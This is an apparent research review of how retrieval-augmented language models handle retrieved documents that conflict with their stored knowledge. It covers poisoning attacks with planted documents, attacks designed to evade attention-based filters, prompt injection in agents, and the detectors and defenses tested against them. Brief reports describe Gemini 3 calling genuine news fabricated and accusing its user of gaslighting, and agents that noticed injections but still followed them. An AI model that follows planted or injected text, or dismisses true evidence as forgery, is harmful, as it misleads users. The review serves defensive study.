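Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as judges. Each judge had to mark an answer correct if it agreed with a reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one, the judges often rejected answers that matched it, despite their instructions. The table shows how many percentage points the judges' accuracy fell when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time.

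| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself had given, so the judge's memory was probably the cause. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 40.3. GPT-5's results show that a stronger model can largely avoid the bias, at least when comparing an answer with a short reference.

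How much this matters depends on the monitor's job. A monitor that checks whether an answer follows a document shouldn't use its own memory, or it may wrongly reject an answer that follows the document in naming Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services. A monitor that checks whether the document contradicts the first model's memory has only its own memory to compare with the document. If the monitor has learned about Garman and the first model hasn't, the monitor will miss the conflict.

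Giving the monitor the first model's closed-book answer would largely solve the second problem, because it would only have to compare two texts. For longer answers, *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method that splits a response into claims and checks each one against each document. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 claims and 10 documents require 200 checks. Giving the checking model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long contexts.

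## Do conflict signals reveal documents planted to mislead?

RAG systems often search collections that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia, the open web or a company's internal wiki. An attacker can plant a false document there to target a particular question. The document has to rank highly in the search for that question and lead the model to the wrong answer the attacker chose, but the attacker needs no access to the model. The usual test is PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack in which a language model writes several passages that support the same false answer. If the question is which mountain is the highest, for example, the passages might name Fuji.

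Planted documents still easily mislead recent models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one short passage per question and tested eight models on questions that a RAG system had answered correctly without the passage. With a PoisonedRAG passage, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 46% of the questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-5.2 to 55%. With the most effective of the five attacks tested, the figures were 76% and 92%. These figures count any response that contains the false answer, so they may include some that mentioned it only to reject it.

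If a model has stored that Everest is the highest mountain and a planted document says it is Fuji, the conflict signals described in earlier sections might reveal that the document is false. If so, a detector that relies on conflict with memory should do well when the model has stored the true answer and badly when it hasn't.

### RevPRAG and the activations behind a poisoned answer

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on the activations of models that had read planted documents. The detector records the activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt, and a small neural network condenses them into a vector. The network is trained to place the vectors for answers of the same kind close together. The detector then labels a new answer "correct" or "poisoned" to match the nearest of 100 reference examples.

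Across five models and three sets of questions, RevPRAG detected between 97.0% and 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of the correct ones. In the default setup, all five retrieved documents were planted, but the results were about as good when only one of the five was.

However, the test compared only successful attacks with correct answers based on accurate documents. It left out the difficult cases that a deployed system would also produce, such as mistakes made without a planted document and correct answers given despite one.

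The results for GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, give reason to doubt that RevPRAG detects conflict with memory. This 1.5-billion-parameter model probably couldn't recall many of the answers in HotpotQA, whose questions usually require two facts (one asks which star of *Assignment to Kill* died in 2000). Yet RevPRAG caught 97.2% of the model's poisoned answers on that set. It may have learned to recognize planted passages, which the attack tailors to the question, whereas the accurate passages came from Wikipedia and other web pages. When Tan and colleagues added spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the accurate passages, the results changed little. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because the mistakes made the accurate passages even less like the planted ones.

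### Confident answers and concentrated attention

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Bites* that conflict with planted documents made Llama 3.1 8B more certain of its answers. When the context contained these documents, the average probability of the tokens in the answer was higher and varied less. Ten sampled answers to the same question were also more alike. A detector that looks for low confidence or inconsistent answers would therefore tend to miss these attacks. Comparing the answer probabilities with and without the documents could still expose them.

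Ren and colleagues traced the confidence to attention. Their detector, D-SCAN, first calculates how much attention the answer pays to each document:

attention per document = (1 / tokens in the document) × sum of the attention from every answer token to every token in the document

Dividing by the number of tokens stops long documents from scoring highly just because they are long. D-SCAN then scales the results so that the shares, *w*, add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

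entropy = −sum of (*w* × ln *w*)

If five documents each receive a 0.2 share of the attention, the entropy of the shares is 1.61, its maximum. If two planted documents receive 0.35 each and the other three receive 0.10 each, the entropy falls to 1.43. A linear classifier combines this entropy with other measures of how attention is spread over documents and individual tokens.

PoisonedRAG passages replaced two of the five genuine documents in half of the test cases. The table shows AUROCs on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. For the last four rows, Ren and colleagues asked a model whether the context was poisoned, without training it for the task.

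| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ReDeEP | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

D-SCAN's figures use ten sampled answers per question. With a single answer, as in normal use, its AUROCs were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88.

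RevPRAG did much worse here than in its own evaluation. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, Tan and colleagues reported that it caught 97.3% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 1.7% of correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 on the same dataset. One plausible reason is that the new test included failed attacks and didn't restrict the clean cases to correct answers, so RevPRAG's original figures seem to depend heavily on how Tan and colleagues chose their cases. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The mixture of planted and genuine documents probably isn't the reason, because RevPRAG had performed well on such mixtures before.

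Ren and colleagues describe the results for untrained models as inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, and suggest that larger models rely too much on retrieved text. But the four models come from three families or generations, which differ in training as well as size. Llama 3.1 8B scored close to chance, although it is about the same size as the best model, Qwen2.5 7B. Only the two Qwen2.5 models allow a fair comparison of sizes, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

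The published scores also count against the explanation. Ren and colleagues report both an F1 score and an AUROC for each model. If each model gave a yes-or-no verdict, these scores imply that Qwen3 30B flagged about 99% of the poisoned contexts in 2Wiki and 85% of the clean ones. Its errors would then come mostly from flagging clean contexts rather than trusting poisoned ones.

### Filtering out the passage that dominates

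In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) use attention to remove suspect passages before the model gives its final answer. They argue that one false passage must influence the answer unusually strongly to outweigh nine genuine ones. They claim only that existing attacks tend to leave a trace in attention, not that attention measures this influence exactly.

The Attention-Variance Filter calculates each passage's percentage of the total attention, then the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the highest percentage and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted. The main experiments used ten passages and a threshold of 26.2. The variance would exceed this threshold if one passage received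 more than about 25% of the attention and the other nine shared the rest equally.

The method depends on four stated assumptions:

- Planted passages are a minority of those retrieved.
- The honest passages agree on the answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The operator can read attention weights, either from the model itself or from a substitute.
- The attack aims to change the answer, rather than the style of the response or the disclosure of private data.

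Choudhary and colleagues first tested whether the variance could identify the poisoned set when given one clean and one poisoned set for the same question. It did so 78% of the time when the attack had worked, compared with 50% for guessing. Used as a filter, the variance cut the attacks' average success rate to between 5% and 7% on three sets of questions, while accuracy without an attack fell by 4 to 6 points. The filter also helped GPT-4o, using attention weights from Mistral 7B because GPT-4o's are not public.

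That last result suggests that the filter doesn't depend on the answering model's memory, since Mistral's memory differs from GPT-4o's. Both this filter and D-SCAN measure whether some documents dominate the answer, and neither compares a document with what the model has stored.

### Lies about things the model never knew

Some defenses use the model's memory directly. TrustRAG groups similar passages and, in its full version, removes passages that disagree with the model's knowledge. AstuteRAG asks the model to weigh the passages against what it knows. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested both against five kinds of single-document attack, and the results varied widely. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o mini, TrustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from 65–89% to 60–82%. With GPT-5.2, AstuteRAG reduced them from 40–99% to 4–12% across all three sets of questions, but it made little difference with DeepSeek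 V4 Flash.

The GPT-5.2 result is the best evidence here that a model's stored knowledge can reveal misleading documents, at least when the model knows a great deal. But a prompt that only told GPT-5.2 to be skeptical of the documents also reduced attack success rates, to 13–37%, so part of the benefit may come from general caution. Attack success rates also don't measure how many correct updates the method would reject.

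Memory is much less useful when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, where its closed-book accuracy was only 15.5%. They planted three passages for each question. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer when at least one planted passage was among the five retrieved, and how often it was right when nothing was planted.

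| Defense | False answer under attack | Correct answer without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| TrustRAG, grouping passages only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, also using memory | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, filtering only high scores | 33.1% | 31.5% |

Consulting memory prevented only about 4 percentage points of additional false answers and cost 8 points of accuracy when there was no attack.

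CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' method, doesn't use the model's stored knowledge. It turns the question and each passage into vectors and looks for a group of passages that resemble both the question and one another. With constant filtering, the model gave the false answer in 13.8% of cases where its closed-book answer had been wrong, compared with 16.7% overall. The defense therefore didn't depend on the model having the correct answer stored, whereas the memory-conflict hypothesis predicts that a detector would.

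Li and colleagues also tried having the model answer from memory when the right answer was stored there and from filtered documents otherwise. Identifying those cases perfectly would have raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 28.2%. Two practical rules, based on the probability and consistency of the closed-book answers, reached only 21.8% and 21.9%, which shows that it is hard to tell when the model has the right answer in memory.

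The methods discussed so far therefore measure quite different things:

| Method | What it measures | Compares documents with memory? |
|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Any difference in activations between successful attacks and correct answers | Not directly |
| D-SCAN and the Attention-Variance Filter | Whether some documents receive much more attention than others | No |
| ReDeEP | Copying from documents, and how much feed-forward blocks change the prediction | Indirectly |
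| TrustRAG, full version | Similar passages, then disagreement with the model's own knowledge | Yes |
| AstuteRAG | The model's own judgment of the passages against its knowledge | Yes |
| CoordGuard | Passages that resemble the question and one another | No |

### True documents that look planted

A true document can dominate attention too. Suppose nine old pages name Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services and one recent news item names Matt Garman. If the model correctly follows the news item, its attention may be as concentrated on that item as it would be on a false one. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove honest passages when very few of them contain the answer. On clean sets of passages, the filter had a false-positive rate of 24% on average and 36% on Natural Questions.

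Methods that treat agreement between documents as a sign of an attack can raise false alarms, because true documents often agree too. When CoordGuard's filter was always on, it removed passages for 90% of questions without an attack. Li and colleagues note that the method checks for coordination, not truth. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several documents. Its false-alarm rate was 13% on ordinary clean retrievals, but 39% on 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer.

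Detection also depends on how many documents are planted. Ren and colleagues always planted two in five. CoordGuard works best against groups. When Li and colleagues kept the question and the genuine documents fixed, the false answer got through 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. In their main test, all three planted passages were among the five retrieved for 52.9% of questions. This fell to 19.9% when the system had to search the whole collection, so a detector also needs to work against a single planted document. Half of the cases in D-SCAN's test were attacks. When attacks are rarer, an alarm is more likely to be false, as the next section explains.

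### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector. Choudhary and colleagues also built attacks that were, by searching for wording that produced the false answer while spreading the model's attention more evenly. These attacks succeeded against the filter 22% of the time on average and up to 35% in one setting. They required access to the model and the exact genuine passages, and took up to five hours of computing per question. The rates are rough because the test covered only 20 questions per set.

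Changes that took less effort had a smaller effect on CoordGuard. When Li and colleagues chose planted passages with lower suspicion scores, the false answer's success rate under constant filtering rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. In a separate test with passages that were less alike, it reached 29.0%. Neither test optimized the attack against the entire system.

An attacker can also target the comparison between a document and the model's memory. Zhurekbay and colleagues designed an attack in which the document mentions the true answer and gives a reason to reject it, so the document itself explains the conflict. Leaving out this denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 points on average across four models. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on RAG systems that resolve conflicts, in which the planted document has to appear more reliable than both the genuine documents and the model's memory.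 Some systems make this easy, such as the one in *ConflictRAG* (2026), which checks whether the model's own answer disagrees with the retrieved evidence and follows the evidence if it does.

Detecting a contradiction doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instructed a DeepSeek model to check for contradictions between documents and ignore suspicious information. It still endorsed the planted claim for 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction, even though its reasoning had identified contradictions. Their system prevents the component that writes the answer from reading the documents and gives it only claims that have passed a check. This reduced endorsements of planted claims from 27.5% to 2.1% across five sets of questions, but the system declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. Planted documents that supported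 one another passed the check about 70% of the time.

### Agents reading web pages and tool results

Agents face a related attack called indirect prompt injection, in which a web page, email or tool result contains instructions for the model. A hidden request to reveal the agent's system prompt contradicts no stored fact, so a measure of conflict with memory cannot detect it, although other internal signals can help.

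Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such signals on Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts, each with a task followed by external content. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating attacks from harmless prompts, with separate values for attacks the model followed and attacks it didn't.

| Method and what it reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
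|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention to the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe: whether the model has met an injection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role Confusion: whether outside text resembles a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| J-Lens: concepts the model could put into words | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| PIShield: whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

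Attention was the best signal that planted text had taken control of the response, while PIShield was the best at finding instructions that the model ignored, so an operator might want both. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which a probe flagged 634 turns that contained an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

These prompts clearly separated the task from the external content, which is often harder to do in a real agent's history. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, where injections appear inside the results of banking and messaging tools. For most of the five model families, it did little better than chance. The method treats a shift of attention away from the user's task as a sign of attack, but they found that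 this sign is less reliable when tool results are long and structured. A trained classifier using the attention of individual heads worked better on several tests but transferred poorly to AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples.

Probes of agents' activations have scored higher, but the scores need similar caution. *DriftNet* (2026) cites AUROCs above 0.90 across eight models for predicting exposure to an injection, along with a warning that near-perfect scores can come from incidental features of the test data. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that agents that reason before acting decide whether to follow an injection during that reasoning, not when they read the planted text. A detector that runs only when a web page arrives may therefore find the injection, but it can't yet tell whether the agent will follow it.

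## What does a detected conflict say about which source is wrong?

A detected conflict is weak evidence about which source is wrong. Accurate documents often contradict a model's stored knowledge because that knowledge is out of date or was never right.

### Conflicts in honest documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, measured how often models' closed-book answers contradict real passages. They took six collections of questions, each paired with a passage containing the right answer, and asked three open models the questions without the passages. They discarded correct answers, as well as wrong ones that the passage didn't contradict, such as answers that were too broad. The table shows the percentage of questions that remained.

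| Questions | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| HotpotQA | 69 | 65 | 57 |
| SQuAD | 67 | 63 | 57 |
| Natural Questions | 54 | 51 | 39 |
| TriviaQA | 33 | 27 | 15 |
| SearchQA | 28 | 24 | 14 |

By design, the document was right and the model was wrong in all of these cases. A detector that treated conflict as a sign of a false document would have been wrong every time. But many of the models' answers were probably guesses rather than stored facts. For example, one question was who headlined "this year's halftime show", which nobody could answer without knowing the year.

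The models usually used the passages correctly. On average, Llama 2 7B switched to the right answer 77.0% of the time, kept its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer the rest of the time. None of the models kept more than 6.2% of its wrong answers on any dataset. Documents can correct models because models tend to follow them, though this tendency also makes models easy to mislead.

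Models were more likely to keep a wrong closed-book answer when the passage also mentioned it. For example, one passage said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the wrong closed-book answer was Beyoncé. Kortukov and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding the wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. Models may be especially prone to this failure with real updates, which often mention the fact they replace. A news item about Matt Garman's appointment at Amazon Web Services, for instance, would probably name his predecessor, Adam Selipsky.

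Real evidence is also less clear than the material in most conflict experiments. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieved web passages about them. Human annotators judged whether each passage supported or refuted its claim, and half of the passages took no clear position or didn't contain enough information to decide. Artificial datasets almost never include such passages, so a detector developed on those datasets may never have learned to handle them.

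Conflicts were also less common in real web passages. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book judgment conflicted with 58% of the supporting passages from the web, compared with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a dataset built from templates, and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, a dataset from Xie and colleagues. The share among all retrieved web passages must be lower than 58%, since half of them had no clear position.

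Hagström and colleagues also found that the artificial datasets were misleading about how models respond to real evidence. On those datasets, a passage contradicting a claim sometimes made a model more likely to accept the claim, which rarely happened with real evidence. Features such as a passage's length or its similarity to the claim were only weakly related to how much the model used the passage. The type of website mattered more, and models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more closely than those from other sites.

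Neither study shows how often the document is the source in error. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Astute RAG* using ordinary search results. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search, and compared its answers with and without the passages. The two answers conflicted in 19.2% of cases. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer based on the passages in the other 52.6%, so knowing only that there was a conflict would barely help an operator tell which answer was right.

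This count includes only changed answers, so it misses conflicts in which Claude kept its remembered answer despite the passages. The balance would also vary with the questions. Adding search results made Claude less accurate overall on general trivia, but more accurate on biomedical questions and questions about obscure subjects.

### Gemini 3 and the current year

Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. Its outdated memory conflicted with the news articles, images and screenshots of search results that Karpathy showed it. It replied that they were fabricated and listed supposed signs that AI had produced them. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the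 year 2025* adds that the model described his messages as gaslighting.

Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized. The facts were the same, but they now came from a tool instead of the user. It is reasonable to distinguish between the two, since a user can easily fake a screenshot, but the model was wrong to take the possibility of forgery as proof of it.

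Access to search didn't fully solve the problem. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War and then read its reasoning. The search had returned real news from 2026, but the model wrote that references to a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". When the user asked about the year's most surprising events, its reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the suspicion mostly wasted computation. A monitor that scanned the reasoning for signs of manipulation would still have raised false alarms about real news.

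In all these cases, a conflict detector would have correctly reported a conflict. The error was inferring that somebody had falsified the evidence.

### How often an alarm is real

Planted documents are probably rare in most systems, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 1 query in 1,000 retrieves a planted document, and a detector flags 90% of those queries and 10% of the rest. A million queries would then include:

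- 1,000 with a planted document, of which the detector flags 900
- 999,000 without one, of which it flags 99,900

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of planted cases flagged / share of other cases flagged)

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The alarm makes a planted document about nine times as likely, but still unlikely.

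The next table shows the percentage of alarms that would be real at different attack and false-alarm rates, assuming the detector catches 90% of planted documents.

| Queries with a planted document | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90.0 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 | 47.6 | 90.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 47.4 |

The top row resembles a typical laboratory test, in which half the cases are attacks. The same detector looks far less useful in the bottom row. A 10% false-alarm rate isn't especially pessimistic, since the Attention-Variance Filter averaged 24% on clean passages.

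Better conflict detection wouldn't fix this, because honest documents can also conflict with the model's memory. If they do so in 19.2% of queries, as in the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a perfect conflict detector would flag all of those queries. Even if it also caught every planted document, only about 1 in 193 alarms would come from one. Reducing false alarms further requires evidence beyond the conflict itself.

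A detected conflict is much more likely to indicate an error of some kind than an attack. In the same test, the answer based on the passages was wrong in nearly half of the conflicts. A conflict can therefore be a good reason to check the answer, even if it is almost worthless as evidence of an attack.

### Dates, reputation and a second source

An operator can improve on the conflict alarm by also checking whether the fact could have changed since the model's training data ended, whether the website is well known, and whether an independent source supports the document or the model's memory.

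The operator can update the odds for each answer in the same way as for the alarm. The percentages in this example are invented and describe flagged documents. The last column gives the probability that the document is planted, given that row and the rows above it.

| Finding | Planted documents | Honest documents | Probability planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| The website is unfamiliar | 80% | 10% | 6.7% |
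| The fact can't have changed since training | 90% | 30% | 17.8% |
| An independent source supports the model's memory | 80% | 10% | 63.4% |

A false page about the capital of France might produce all of these findings. A genuine news item about Matt Garman might produce the opposite ones: the website is well known, the job can change hands, and no independent source supports the model's memory. On the same figures, the probability that the news item is planted is about 1 in 16,000, even though the detector flagged it too.

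The calculation assumes that the findings are independent among planted documents and among honest ones, but often they aren't. Two pages may repeat the same press release, or an attacker may plant several documents that support one another. An attacker can also invent a date or edit a page on a reputable site, such as Wikipedia. Honest sources can also agree on something false because they repeat a common misconception. Chen and colleagues cite the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. When they put common misconceptions in the context, the accuracy of ordinary RAG fell to 15%.

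It may be safer to have the operator's own software make these checks than the model. Hagström and colleagues found that models relied on a passage about as much whether or not it cited outside sources. The date is particularly important, because Marjanović and colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when the fact could change.

### Comparing the model's confidence in each answer

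In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether a model's confidence can help a system work out which source is wrong without outside checks. They wrote nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and altered names ranged from similar (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to absurd (Blob Lawnface).

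*ClashEval* includes cases in which the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, so a model can't do well just by ignoring documents, as it could on tests that use only false ones. The table shows how often each model followed the document and how often it kept its own answer, as percentages.

| Model | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept memory | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept memory |
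|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |

All six models followed correct documents more often than false ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But much of that ability may have come from rejecting implausible values. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg when the document gave it, but it also accepted a false value of 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to its original answer of 20 mg.

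The models also followed the context less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. In the models whose output probabilities are available, the context-following rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing between answers. The system generates one answer with the document and one without it (the closed-book answer), averages the token probabilities in each, and keeps the answer with the higher average. This favors the document too much, because models tend to give very high probabilities to answers they've just read. An improved version compares percentiles instead. Suppose a closed-book answer has an average probability of 0.80, higher than 85% of closed-book answers, and a document-based answer has an average of 0.90, higher than only 30% of document-based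 answers. The improved rule would choose the closed-book answer.

These are GPT-4o's results as percentages of all conflict cases, with equal weight given to cases where the document was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Rule | Correct answers | Wrongly followed document | Wrongly kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 30.4 | 2.1 |
| Higher probability | 69.3 | 19.4 | 4.3 |
| Higher percentile | 75.4 | 10.7 | 8.5 |

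The percentile rule prevented many errors, but it quadrupled the rate at which GPT-4o rejected a correct document in favor of a wrong memory. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong. When the document is wrong, the rule reduces the rate of wrongly following it by 39.4 percentage points (twice the change in the table, because only half of the cases are of this kind). When the document is right, the rule increases the rate of wrongly keeping memory by 12.8 points. If *f* is the fraction of conflicts in which the document is wrong, the two effects balance when:

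39.4 × *f* = 12.8 × (1 − *f*)

This gives an *f* of about 0.25. The rule should help if documents are wrong in more than a quarter of conflicts, as they were in the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search results. It would do harm in a system with reliable documents, where most conflicts come from outdated memory. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains more errors than would occur in ordinary use.

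### Asking the model to weigh its sources

The model can also make the comparison itself. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim for situated faithfulness, which means that a model answers correctly whether or not its context is right. They measure it by asking each question once with a correct document and once with a false one, then averaging the accuracy. Their six datasets include RedditQA, whose false documents are real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes.

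They compared rules based on confidence with prompts that warned the model the document might be wrong and let the model decide whether to trust it. One prompt asked only for a final answer. The other had the model answer separately from memory and from the document, then reason about which answer was more reliable.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 53.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
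| Always ignoring the document | 70.8 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Keeping the closed-book answer if confidence in it is high | 74.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Letting the model decide (better of the two prompts) | 78.1 | 69.5 | 55.7 |

Letting the model decide worked best for the two stronger models, while the confidence rule worked better for Llama. Among the rules using answer probabilities, one based on the model's confidence in its closed-book answer did better than one based on its confidence in the document's answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are better at judging their own knowledge than at judging a document.

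These scores depend heavily on half the documents being false, as the second row shows. GPT-4o would have scored 70.8% without any documents, well above its score with the ordinary prompt. A method can therefore gain a lot on this measure just by making the model rely less on the documents.

This lowers accuracy when the document is a genuine update. On FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts, the prompt with written reasoning lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy with correct documents from 96.3% to 82.7%, while raising its accuracy with false documents from 2.3% to 47.0%. By the same calculation as before, the prompt would improve overall accuracy on this dataset only if more than about 23% of the documents were false.

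*Astute RAG* gives the model more material to compare. The method has three steps, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) also outlines:

1. Before seeing any documents, the model writes down what it knows about the question. It can write nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this text to the retrieved passages, labels each item as memory or external, and has the model group the items that agree.
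3. The model proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable, considering the sources, how many agree and how thorough they are.

In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it wrote from memory wrongly named Zachary Levi, and so did one of the retrieved passages. Four other passages named Jason Lee. The model grouped the passages by answer and chose Lee, even though both its memory and a document supported the wrong answer.

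The method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall accuracy from 55.5% with ordinary RAG to 61.7%, using less than 5% more tokens. When the answers with and without documents conflicted, it chose the right one about 80% of the time. Always trusting memory would have been right 47.4% of the time, and always trusting the documents 52.6%. This is good evidence that a capable model can often identify which source is wrong when the documents are ordinary search results.

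The labels don't seem to account for most of the benefit, since removing them lowered overall accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%. The conflicts also came from ordinary search errors, which are easier to outvote than documents written to deceive. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that the method helped GPT-5.2 a great deal against deliberate attacks but made little difference with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Training a model to choose

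Developers can also train the model to choose between the sources. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write pairs of arguments. For one argument, they told the model which source was right and it explained why. For the other, they told it that the wrong source was right, so it defended that one. They then trained the model to make the first kind of argument more likely. This raised its overall score to 62.4%, the best result for that model. But when given a correct document on FreshQA, it answered only 70.0% of questions correctly, compared with 91.3% using the ordinary prompt.

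A more recent method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* explains that if a model always follows a false document during ordinary reinforcement learning, it never produces the correct answer it remembers, so training can't reward that answer. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore has the model generate some answers without the document, calculates how likely it would be to give those same answers with the document present, and trains it to make the successful ones more likely.

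To decide which answers to reinforce, the method pools the answers generated with and without the document and compares each one's reward with the average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the document is false, and the model gets three of four closed-book answers right but only one of four with the document. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average and standard deviation across all eight answers are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Since most of the right answers came from memory, training makes the model more likely to answer from memory when it sees that document.

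The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on questions with several conflicting facts, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning using documents.

| Memory | Document | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4 | 22.6 |

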